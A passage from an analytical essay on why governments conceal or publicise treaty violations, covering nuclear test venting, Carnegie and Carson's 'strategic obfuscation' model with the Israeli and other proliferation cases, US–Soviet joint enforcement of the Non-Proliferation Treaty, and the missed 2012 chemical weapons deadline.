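The negotiators handled a similar problem more openly in the 150-kiloton treaty. Weapons designers wanted to test close to the limit but could not predict yields exactly, so the parties agreed to treat "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" as grounds for consultation rather than as violations. The American government gave this understanding to the Senate along with the treaty. The parties were still tolerating breaches, but outsiders could read the terms and object to them, which nobody outside a few ministries could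 do with the notes about debris.

### Going public in the 1980s

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. It dealt mostly with other treaties, but the administration's next report, in February 1985, said that Soviet leaks violated the 1963 treaty. American officials had been collecting evidence of these leaks for two decades.

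Publicly accusing the Soviets of violations had become more useful politically. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests and wanted to renegotiate the verification rules of the treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons, a limit it suspected the Soviets of exceeding. Soviet violations of any test treaty strengthened its case. The United States also had less reason to keep quiet, because talks on a complete ban had stopped in 1980.

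The reporting inequality needs a correction to account for this. It assumes that when A reports B, B reports A and both have to stop. But nobody could make the Americans or the Soviets stop. If both carry on after an exchange of accusations, A keeps its gain *g* and still suffers the harm *h*, so that silence is worth *g* − *h* and reporting is worth *g* − *h* + *r* − *s*. The first two terms cancel, and A reports whenever

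*r* > *s*

Suppose that in 1975 a public accusation would have brought Washington 1 unit of political benefit and done 3 units of damage to negotiations. If by 1985 the benefit had risen to 3 and the damage had fallen to 1, Washington would have switched from silence to reporting, even with the same leaks and instruments.

This version fits the 1980s better than 1965. In 1965 Seaborg thought a strong protest could restrict American testing, so for him *g* was at stake. By the 1980s, both governments had learned from twenty years of fruitless complaints how little an accusation would change.

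The Soviet Union did retaliate with an accusation of its own. When it resumed testing in February 1987, after a pause that Washington had refused to join, the Americans promptly accused it of contaminating the air beyond its borders. In May it formally protested American tests from that February and March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*. Gennady Gerasimov, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, called American violations "regular and systematic" and dismissed the American charge as an attempt to distract attention from American testing.

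A country that relied on the United States and the Soviet Union for information would therefore have heard little in 1975 and a great deal in 1987. This kind of tolerance has a serious weakness, because outsiders cannot treat silence as a sign of compliance. They also have some reason to doubt accusations, since a government that gains from making a charge may exaggerate it. Gerasimov did not say whether the radiation was high enough to endanger anyone. If the American charge of 1987 was correct, the publicity did not stop the leaks.

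### Neighbours and people downwind

Any debris that fell abroad fell on countries that had no part in the exchanges. The American telegrams mention advance notice to only one other government, Britain, an original party to the treaty. Japan found radioactivity on the ground in 1965 and had the means to announce it. Mexico may not have been able to measure any debris that reached it from Pike. Canada could measure Baneberry's debris but chose not to complain formally.

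By September 1984, 111 countries had signed the treaty, so a neighbouring country usually had the legal standing to object. But the treaty had no inspectorate to provide evidence and no body to hear complaints. The smaller parties could not change the rules by themselves, because an amendment needed the approval of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as well as a majority of all parties. In 1988, six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the treaty to all underground tests. At the parties' conference in January 1991, the United States made clear that it would block the change.

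People living near the test sites had even less protection. The treaty restricted only debris that crossed the testing state's border, so it allowed any amount to fall within Nevada or Kazakhstan. A family downwind of Semipalatinsk could have been exposed to much more radiation than anyone in Japan, and Washington would still have had no grounds for complaint.

Officials reported only small amounts of radioactivity abroad. American agencies found no measurable exposure from the Soviet debris in 1965 and no health effects from Baneberry at the Canadian border. If they were right, the harm to the rival government, *h*, was close to zero, which helps to explain why neither side pressed harder. But the United States had itself caused the Baneberry leak, and neighbours without good instruments had to rely on its finding.

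### Did silence save the treaty?

A defender of the two governments would say that they had their priorities right, because the treaty's main purpose was to end nuclear explosions in the open air, and both countries complied with that. The National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the result a significant public health success. One Soviet test in 1961 had a yield of 57 megatons, about 400 times that of the leaking explosion of January 1965. The defender would add that ending tests like that was worth tolerating a few underground leaks, and that a public fight over the leaks might have given the treaty's opponents on either side an excuse to leave.

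American political events in 1963 support this view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, backed the treaty only after the administration promised to continue a comprehensive programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved it by 80 to 19. Seaborg complained in 1965 that he was caught between that promise and a reading of the treaty that allowed no leaks. Strictly enforcing the debris rule could have destroyed the bargain that made the treaty possible.

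The National Security Archive also notes that the treaty made underground testing routine, which helped both countries develop new weapons. For governments that wanted to end all testing, this was a serious failure, and publicity about the leaks might have strengthened their case. The publicity would not necessarily have destroyed the treaty, which survived the open accusations of the 1980s. By then, however, neither country had tested in the atmosphere for more than twenty years, and both had long experience of testing underground, so they had little reason to leave.

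Officials in 1965 did not have that reassurance, because the treaty was less than two years old. Their caution is easier to defend than the secrecy of 1975, which seems to have been meant mainly to protect the two new treaties on underground explosions. The United States had still not ratified either of them ten years later.

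## American silence about other states' nuclear weapons programmes

The United States had leaks of its own to protect when it played down the Soviet ones, but it had no such reason to hide other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had already tested them, so the United States could keep its arsenal without cheating. It was also the treaty's strongest supporter, yet it concealed much of what it knew about programmes in five other countries.

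*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that American officials deliberately withheld evidence of other states' violations largely to protect the rule against nuclear weapons, because they feared that exposing one violation would cause others. The paper calls such withholding by an enforcer "strategic obfuscation".

### An enforcer, a violator and an onlooker

Carnegie and Carson's model has three states. A may break the rule. E is an enforcer with good intelligence and some power to punish. B is an onlooker, such as A's neighbour, that has complied so far. They move in this order:

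1. A has either a lot or a little to gain from a violation, and decides whether to commit one. E sees the decision, but B does not.
2. If A has violated, E finds out how severely it can punish A, and either publishes its evidence or hides it.
3. If E publishes, A can give up its programme and escape punishment, or carry on and suffer it. B sees all of this.
4. B decides whether to violate too. If E has published nothing, B knows only that.

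E wants as many states as possible to comply. Hiding a violation harms E slightly, partly because the secret may come out later and embarrass it. In this example, E gains 10 for each complying state and loses 1 for hiding a violation.

| Would A stop if exposed? | Would B copy a violation that continued? | Value to E of publishing | Value to E of hiding | E's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 20 | 9 | Publishes |
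| No | No | 10 | 9 | Publishes |
| No | Yes | 0 | 9 | Hides |

In the last row, publishing loses both states, while hiding at least keeps B.

The column for hiding assumes that B keeps complying when it hears nothing, which makes sense only if B can't tell whether A is complying or E is hiding a violation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that A has little to gain from violating and therefore complies, and a 50% chance that E can punish a violator hard enough to make it stop. E publishes the violations it can reverse and hides the rest. B then hears nothing in 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% of cases. A has secretly violated in 10 of every 90 such cases, or about 11%.

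Now suppose complying leaves B better off by 2 if A has complied, and worse off by 6 if A has not. When B hears nothing from E, its expected gain from complying is (0.8 × 2) − (0.1 × 6) = 1, so it complies. But if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A has little to gain, its expected gain is (0.5 × 2) − (0.25 × 6) = −0.5, and B starts its own programme. E can no longer reassure B by keeping quiet, so it might as well publish. The same happens if B can work out for certain what A will do.

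E preserves the agreement partly to the detriment of B, which is complying with it. In the 10% of cases where A has secretly violated the agreement, B would have been better off by 6 if it had known and responded.

The reporting inequality can cover these cases if *s* also includes E's expected loss from any further violations that a report would provoke. If A will not stop, E still reports when *r* > *s*, as the superpowers did in the 1980s. If *r* is 2 and *s* is 1, E reports. But if a report also has a 40% chance of prompting B to violate, and E would lose 5 if B did, then *s* rises by 2 to 3 and E stays silent.

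### Why an onlooker might follow

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why B might respond to an exposed violation with one of its own. One is the threat mechanism, which is self-defence. A country that learns its enemy is building a bomb may want one too, and proof might justify the expense and diplomatic trouble when suspicion alone might not.

The pessimism mechanism can affect countries that A does not threaten. Governments obey a rule partly because they think that others obey it and would condemn them for breaking it. If they learn that violations are common, they may conclude that nobody cares much about the rule and that breaking it would hurt their reputations little. Sociologists have long argued that many social rules survive because people do not know how often others break them. Some studies of tax reporting have found that people become more willing to cheat when they learn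 how many others do.

The formal model covers only the first of these mechanisms. To keep the mathematics manageable, Carnegie and Carson assume that B's reward for complying does not depend on how many others comply, so in the model B follows A only because matching A's weapons makes B safer. The argument for the pessimism mechanism rests on the sociology and on what American officials wrote at the time.

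### Thirteen cases

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson looked for states that had secretly pursued a military nuclear capability after the norm against proliferation took hold in the late 1960s and had not yet openly tested or announced a weapon. They found twelve countries, and counted Iraq twice because American policy towards it changed in 1990.

They then used declassified intelligence assessments, cables and memos, along with other historians' work, to establish whether American officials believed each violator would give up its programme under pressure, and whether they expected more countries to seek nuclear weapons in response. They rated the risk of such a response as high if officials expected it from at least two other states, or if the programme became an issue before 1979, when the treaty was still fragile.

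| What American officials believed | Programmes | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to stop, and others likely to follow | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Concealed |
| Hard to stop, but others unlikely to follow | Brazil, Argentina | Publicised |
| Possible to stop, and others likely to follow | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Publicised |
| Possible to stop, and others unlikely to follow | Libya, Algeria | Publicised |

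All thirteen cases fit the prediction, though classifying some of them took judgement. "Publicised" covers private disclosure to other governments and authorised leaks as well as public statements. On that definition, Washington publicised Pakistan's programme in the 1970s, when it gave France intelligence to stop the sale of a nuclear plant. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this in a footnote but count Pakistan as concealed because of what happened from 1980 onwards. Similarly, the United States openly took credit for stopping a nuclear test in South Africa in 1977 and only later turned to concealment. Somebody leaked the existence of Algeria's secret reactor to a newspaper in April 1991, while officials were still debating what to do, so nobody can be sure what they would have chosen.

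India is an odder case because it set off a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The US government hid its conclusion that India would go on to build weapons. According to a 1985 US intelligence review, this ambiguity was attractive because it meant that members of the non-proliferation regime "can pretend nothing has happened".

### How Washington came to accept a secret Israeli bomb

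Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American officials worked out its purpose in December 1960, and within months the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons before the end of the decade. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson arranged annual inspections, but *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) says the Israelis were adept at hiding what mattered. By late 1966 Israel was on the verge of having a weapon and had decided not to test one.

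In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke took this to mean that it would not possess them. Rabin argued that a country introduced a weapon only when it had tested and publicly declared it. Warnke realised from this answer that Israel already had the bomb.

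Richard Nixon became president two months later. Burr and Cohen's later collection of documents, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014), shows that most of his senior officials thought an Israeli bomb would endanger American interests. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret study of what to do. He excluded the government's arms control agency. The study also went ahead without Glenn Seaborg's Atomic Energy Commission, even though it conducted the visits to Dimona.

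The officials in the study agreed that Israel should sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and halt its weapons programme, but they disagreed about how hard to press it. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted a tougher approach from the start. On 14 July David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to exert pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

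Five days later, Kissinger (1969) took a different view in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*. He argued that the United States could not control the programme "and may not want to try to", but that it might persuade the Israelis to keep their weapons secret. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and he thought secrecy would be good enough because the programme would have no international consequences until the public knew about it.

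Kissinger told Nixon that Israel was more likely than almost any other country to use nuclear weapons, because its survival really was under threat, as Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969* reported from the released papers. He also gave the arguments against his own idea of delivering the jets on condition that Israel did not announce its weapons. The United States would be complicit if it ignored the weapons and delivered the jets, which would be "an indefensible record" for a government that claimed to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel could also let the world know indirectly that it had the weapons, without breaking any promise.

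Nixon approved the memo's guidance for talks with Rabin and cancelled a committee meeting on the subject, according to *The Rogers Plan*, a State Department collection of documents from the period. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state, asked Rabin what Israel intended to do about the treaty. They also asked for an assurance that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and for a promise not to produce or deploy Israel's Jericho missile. But Nixon did not want to use the Phantom jets as leverage, so the two men had nothing to threaten Rabin with, and Rabin avoided answering.

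American inspectors made their last visit to Dimona the same month. They could not examine the site fully, and the ambassador asked for another visit without success. The inspectors had access to the building but lacked the political support to ask awkward questions there. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) quotes their complaint that their own government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

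On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, alone in the Oval Office. No record of the conversation has surfaced. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged, in some form, that Israel had reached a weapons capability. Nixon told Meir, as Kissinger later reminded him, that his main concern was that Israel should make "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and conduct no tests. Nixon had in effect accepted Rabin's definition of "introduction".

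In October, Rabin gave his answers, the first of which was that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked him how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin replied only that the Israelis preferred their own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the answer anyway, because it would give the US government a "rationale for standing down". In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House stopped the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who were still trying to arrange one that summer.

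Carnegie and Carson find signs of both mechanisms in the American debate. One of Kissinger's advisers feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection until they could build weapons of their own. The State Department's planning staff worried about countries much further away and expected a known Israeli bomb to make other technically capable states less likely to sign the treaty.

By then the secret was not very well kept. President Nasser of Egypt had publicly warned of a future Israeli arsenal in 1960, and the *New York Times* reported on the weapons in 1970. American officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that if such a statement leaked, it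 "would have the effect of fact". Other states may therefore suspect a violation for years and still respond less strongly than they would to official confirmation.

### Why Brazil and South Korea got different treatment

American officials also doubted they could stop Brazil. By 1983 they believed Brazil could produce highly enriched uranium, a bomb material, by the mid-1990s, and Brazilian officials boasted that they knew how to resist American pressure. But the country most likely to follow Brazil was Argentina, and the two had held nuclear talks on and off since 1967. Neither thought the other meant to build weapons. The United States therefore had little to gain by hiding Brazil's programme, and publicised it.

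Publicity did not have its usual effect on Argentina and Brazil. American pressure annoyed them so much that they put aside their differences and cooperated on nuclear technology. Some historians believe the pressure also led Argentina to expand its programme. Argentina ended its programme in 1990, more because of domestic changes than because of American pressure. Brazil dismantled its own programme in the same year.

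South Korea resembles Israel more closely. It was a friendly country with dangerous enemies, and when American intelligence discovered its weapons programme in the mid-1970s, officials worried about how Japan and North Korea would react. But the United States had more leverage over South Korea, as its largest trading partner and the guarantor of its security. Washington threatened to withhold $225 million a year in military aid as well as loans for the nuclear industry, and South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

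Even so, Washington did not publicly accuse its ally. Officials talked privately to the countries that might supply nuclear equipment, and leaked the story to newspapers. They did much the same with Taiwan. Carnegie and Carson reasonably count this as publicity, because the information reached people who could act on it. But it shows that "exposure" can mean telling a few selected governments, which is little help to a country that isn't told.

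### Concern for the treaty, or for friends?

Carnegie and Carson argue that friendship with Washington does not fully explain which nuclear programmes it concealed. Washington exposed those of Libya, North Korea and Iraq after 1990, all hostile states, and concealed those of Israel and Pakistan, which were partners. But it also concealed India's programme and Iraq's earlier one, though neither state was an American ally, and exposed those of South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection.

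India, South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, but Iraq is much weaker evidence. Iraq was not an ally in the 1980s, but the United States wanted more trade and closer relations with it. Intelligence officials raised concerns about Iraq's nuclear purchases in 1985 and again in 1988, and by late 1989 they had strong evidence of a weapons effort. American leaders did not mention the matter in talks with Iraq or in public. In July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered on the border with Kuwait, officials proposed sharing the evidence with other countries and exposing Iraq's foreign suppliers. Relations with Iraq were collapsing while the prospects for international pressure were improving, so either could explain the change in policy.

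Carnegie and Carson concede that their mechanisms were not the only cause of American silence about Pakistan. Congress had passed laws that would cut off aid if the president acknowledged a Pakistani bomb, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The Reagan administration kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device long after it knew otherwise. Carnegie and Carson note that Washington had decided on concealment before the Soviet invasion of December 1979, but they also say that it did not try to hide the programme before 1980, so the timing supports their argument only slightly.

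A government might also keep quiet about a violation it cannot stop, to avoid looking weak. This explanation fits the evidence poorly, because the United States publicised the Brazilian and Argentine programmes even though it did not expect to stop them.

A legal objection is that, of the five states whose programmes Washington concealed, only Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa did not join until 1991, so strictly speaking these four did not violate it. Carnegie and Carson answer that governments treated the ban on new nuclear arsenals as universal, and that American officials expected programmes outside the treaty to affect the decisions of its members. That is a fair defence of their theory about norms, but the cases still contain only one clear example of an enforcer hiding a treaty member's violation.

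Carnegie and Carson also consider whether Washington hid the programmes of non-members because the International Atomic Energy Agency was less likely to find them. The cases do not fit this explanation, since Iraq was a member and Brazil, Argentina and Algeria were not. In any case, the agency was mostly limited to inspecting sites that governments had declared, so American officials had little reason to fear that it would contradict them.

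The Israeli case raises a more difficult problem for the model, in which E's power to punish is a matter of luck and E hides the violation only if it turns out to be weak. Nixon chose to be weak, even though Laird, Packard and Richardson all favoured pressure of some kind and the United States had fighter jets that Israel badly wanted. Nobody knows whether a threat to withhold them would have worked. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the region, thought that half-measures would be futile and that open pressure would cause a political uproar at home. But the judgement that Israel would not comply partly reflected Nixon's unwillingness to force it to.

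Nixon did not clearly share the enforcer's goals either. In February 1969 he decided to go ahead with ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the same decision he forbade officials to plan pressure on other countries to join. Around that time, Kissinger told two members of his staff that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb, and that the United States should not interfere. Cohen and Burr conclude that Nixon and Kissinger distinguished between friends and foes. Kissinger's memo expressed concern about further proliferation. He may well have meant it, but it was also a convenient argument for a policy that avoided a fight with Israel.

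The evidence comes from a single government's archives, which limits what it can show. The documents are more candid than speeches because officials did not expect the public to read them. Carnegie and Carson quote a 1975 CIA analysis that recommended delaying new countries' nuclear "debuts" to slow the momentum of proliferation, which is very close to their own argument. But officials also write memos to win arguments and to justify decisions after the fact. Much of the intelligence on Israel remains classified, and the most important conversation left no record. Any concealment that succeeded completely would be missing from the sample. The cases also do not establish that other enforcers, such as the Soviet Union or China, would behave the same way.

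### Can exposure weaken an agreement?

If Carnegie and Carson are right, a true and well-documented report of a violation can sometimes weaken an agreement, and a government that sincerely supports the rules may suppress the report for that reason. The exposure condition then fails even though the party with the evidence has kept every promise and regrets the violation. Arms control experts, by contrast, tend to assume that more openness makes agreements stronger.

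Their evidence explains American behaviour better than it proves that American fears were justified. They quote a 1991 warning that open acknowledgement of nuclear weapons by India and Pakistan could revive Brazil's dormant programme. India and Pakistan openly tested weapons in May 1998, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year. The treaty was much stronger in 1998 than in 1969, so the earlier fears may still have been sensible. But an enforcer that wants to avoid a confrontation can easily persuade itself that revealing the truth would be too dangerous.

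An AI agreement could strengthen the temptation to stay silent about violations. A country that learned of its neighbour's bomb needed years to build its own, which left time for diplomacy. But Aarne and Petrie warned that a government whose chips are unrestricted could start forbidden work almost immediately. An inspector who expected other governments to do this might hesitate to publish evidence of a violation.

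Hiding violations can prevent more proliferation in the short run, but over time it weakens the trust on which the agreement depends. In an informal extension of their model, Carnegie and Carson repeat the game and let B learn a little from other sources. B gradually discovers that silence does not mean compliance. Eventually it assumes the worst whenever it hears nothing, and arms itself. Potential violators, meanwhile, have less to fear from an enforcer that may protect them.

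Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, may help in some conditions. If a monitor sees every violation and has to report it, silence means that A has complied, and B has no reason to arm itself on suspicion alone. The drawback is that the monitor must also report irreversible violations, and B may respond by arming itself. In the earlier example, these were the 10% of cases in which E had kept quiet to stop B from following A.

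International organisations also have some discretion in how they report violations. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, found that the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently, and that Iran had tried to exploit the differences. He recommended clarifying the agency's technical and legal basis for reporting violations.

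A duty to report also has limited value if the monitor can detect little on its own. In 1992 the agency learned about suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea from satellite images that the United States chose to share. In the 1970s its inspectors missed a probable diversion of nuclear fuel in Taiwan, and an American team found the evidence. In the 1980s the United States had better information about Iraq than the agency did but did not share it, and the agency discovered the weapons programme only after the Gulf War.

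## American and Soviet cooperation against third states

Washington mostly decided by itself to keep quiet about Israel and Pakistan, but it worked closely with Moscow on the wider question of which countries should have nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials shared sensitive intelligence and met regularly to discuss countries that worried either of them, according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*. They supported each other so often that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

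A country that relies on two rivals to verify a treaty might welcome their cooperation against third states, because neither rival is then likely to shelter one that cheats. It should still ask how the rivals treat their own obligations.

### Part cartel, part bargain

Scholars have usually explained the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed a rule that preserved their own advantage, or as a bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the treaty needed both. A few states wanted the bomb whatever the treaty offered, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only because most states complied willingly.

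The willing states also depended on the coercion, because a government that gives up the bomb wants some assurance that its neighbours will not get one. The historian Hal Brands, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), identifies this expectation as crucial to the theory.

The bargain benefits both superpowers only if they have few enough hold-outs to coerce, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a superpower that helps an ally get the bomb gains 3 units of strength and its rival loses 3, but the helper also loses 2 units of influence over the ally, which now needs its protection less. If both superpowers arm their allies, the changes in strength cancel out and each ends up with −2. If both refuse, and also stop everyone else from getting the bomb, each loses only what it uses on enforcement. If coercing one hold-out uses 0.2 units from each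 superpower, each loses 1 unit with 5 hold-outs, which is better than losing 2. They break even at 10 hold-outs, and with 30 each loses 6, so they would do better to let the bomb spread.

Each superpower would do best if it armed its ally while the other held back, for a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. Coe and Vaynman therefore see the cooperation as a way to avoid exploitation by the other side as well as to share the burden. Rivalry works here as the supporters of adversarial separation hope, because Moscow had good reason to watch for American bombs in West German hands and to protest if it found any.

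Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers agreed to it privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of some other states. "Joint enforcement" is more exact, because two states can coerce a third without hiding or excusing anyone's violation.

### Why the superpowers changed course

The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in helping selected allies. Moscow gave China technical help until the two fell out. The United States began sharing some of its nuclear technology within NATO after the crises of 1956 and 1957 strained the alliance. It later proposed the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, which Moscow feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

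Coe and Vaynman argue that trouble with newly armed allies changed both governments' minds. France tested a bomb in 1960 and became a difficult member of NATO. China tested one in October 1964, when it was already quarrelling openly with Moscow. In the example above, the superpowers had expected to lose perhaps 0.5 units of influence by arming an ally, but learned that they would lose 2. A loss of 0.5 would not have justified giving up 1 for enforcement.

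After the Chinese nuclear test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to review American policy. The committee warned that the spread of nuclear weapons would reduce American influence, and recognised that the United States could prevent that spread only with Soviet help (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, reviewing Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*).

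Washington then gave up the Multilateral Force. The two governments agreed on the wording of the treaty's first article, which forbids the nuclear powers to hand over nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet settled it. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, counts the agreement on NATO nuclear sharing as a successful case of cooperation between enemies.

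### Testing the theory

To test their account, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how each superpower reacted when a state stayed out of the treaty or failed to comply with it. If the superpowers had reacted as ordinary Cold War rivals, a country under pressure from one could often have turned to the other for support. If they were enforcing the treaty together, both should have opposed the country's programme, or at least not helped it.

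The data supported the claim that the superpowers jointly enforced the treaty. They pressured non-nuclear states to accept it, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and did not offer aspiring nuclear powers assistance or reassurance. Coe later added that after the mid-1960s the United States had opposed any other state getting the bomb, including states it only suspected of interest. He and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which contradicts earlier studies.

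The American and Soviet refusals to help other states build nuclear weapons are fairly weak evidence of coordination, because two governments that each disliked new nuclear powers would refuse separately. Their regular meetings and exchange of intelligence are stronger evidence. A state can also count as an opponent of a violation throughout without ever reporting it to the violator's neighbours. The United States, for example, tried for years to restrain Israel's weapons programme and then helped to conceal it.

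### Was it France, China or Germany?

Miller agrees that American policy hardened in the 1960s but thinks China's nuclear test was the cause. In 1963, American intelligence judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme if China set off a bomb. After China did so, a new estimate put the chances of an Indian programme at better than even. Miller argues that Washington came to oppose any new country getting the bomb because it feared that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own.

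Coe replies that the change began earlier. From 1961 the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from getting nuclear weapons, put locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, and supported a UN resolution that foreshadowed the treaty. Miller answers that these steps reflected Kennedy's own beliefs and his worries about West Germany and China. Kennedy even offered France missiles if it would join the Multilateral Force. Miller's argument about timing is stronger, since Coe and Vaynman themselves write that Washington dropped the Multilateral Force after deliberations that followed the Chinese test.

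Miller argues that each new nuclear power set off several more. Coe reasonably asks how, in that case, the United States stopped most other countries from getting nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India had succeeded. Coe answers that Moscow helped, and that it would never have enforced a rule that let only America's friends have the bomb.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed the article for Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that either France or China was decisive. He thinks the superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could devastate the other, and that the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no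 serious international tension.

The Soviet Union accordingly did not criticise India for testing a nuclear device in 1974. West Germany had by then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a nuclear India might be useful against China. The United States tightened controls on nuclear exports after the test, but did not share its forecast that India would build an arsenal. Pakistan, which had the most to fear from such an arsenal, could not count on either superpower to warn it.

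Nuti's criticism therefore matters more to a third state than the dispute over dates. The superpowers enforced the rule most seriously where a new bomb would have endangered them. A smaller country benefits from joint enforcement when its fears happen to match those of a superpower, as Poland's fears of a German bomb presumably did.

Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier cooperation fits the theory. The superpowers helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and signed the test ban in 1963, before the change that Coe and Vaynman describe. One possible answer is that neither step required a superpower to give up arming its allies, so both were easier to accept.

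### Compulsory inspections for some

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. It does not require this of the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China).

All five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have since made voluntary agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which they offer some civilian facilities for inspection and exclude military ones. President Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967, during the treaty negotiations. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had complained that inspectors would burden their companies and might reveal commercial secrets, while American competitors would not be inspected. The offer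 partly addressed this complaint, but the United States kept the right to remove a facility from the list of those open to inspection.

The difference has a technical reason. The inspectors check that a country is not diverting material from reactors to bombs, and a country that may legally build bombs has little reason to hide doing so. Inspecting its power stations would show only that those stations were not supplying its weapons programme.

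The nuclear powers also promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspections for either promise. Other members have to rely largely on the nuclear powers to watch one another.

The exposure condition applies differently to each promise. If Moscow had secretly given bombs to an ally, Washington would have suffered serious harm and gained a great deal by exposing the transfer. Neither superpower had much reason to denounce the other for disarming too slowly, because both wanted to keep their weapons. Their combined stockpiles kept growing for almost two decades after 1968. Everyone knew this, but the states that objected had no means of making the superpowers change course.

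### The missed deadline for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, applies the same rules to every member. Each must destroy all its chemical weapons under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention allowed ten years for this and a single extension of up to five more, so the last possible date was 29 April 2012. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stockpiles, both missed that deadline.

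By the end of 2011, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 51,505 tonnes, or 72% of what its members had declared, which left about 20,000 tonnes. The United States had started with nearly 28,000 tonnes and had destroyed 90% of its Category 1 weapons, the most dangerous class, so it had a little under 3,000 tonnes left. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and had destroyed only 60% of its Category 1 weapons, so it still had roughly 16,000. Libya, with a far smaller stockpile, was also going to be late.

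All three were open about the problem and notified the OPCW in advance that they would miss the deadline. In a speech that the OPCW published, its director-general told the annual conference of members that the convention's negotiators had not foreseen the causes of the American and Russian delays. Destroying nerve gas safely is slow and expensive. Most governments blamed the delays on technical and economic difficulties, according to a briefing by CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy.

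The members could not extend the deadline again, because the convention forbids it. They also did not want to declare three states in violation. On 1 December 2011 they adopted a compromise, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). It left the deadline as it was, accepted that any failure would be "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states, and told them to finish in the shortest possible time. They would continue to pay for both the destruction and its verification. The decision also imposed a good deal of extra reporting:

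| Who | Extra duty | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The three late states | A plan listing each destruction site, its weapons, a yearly schedule and a completion date | Once, just after the deadline |
| The three late states | A progress report and closed briefing for the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body | Every regular session |
| The director-general | A separate written report based on what the inspectors found | Every regular session |
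| All members | A review of progress at a special meeting | Every year |
| An Executive Council delegation | Visits to destruction sites and officials | Every year, alternating between the United States and Russia; Libya every second year |

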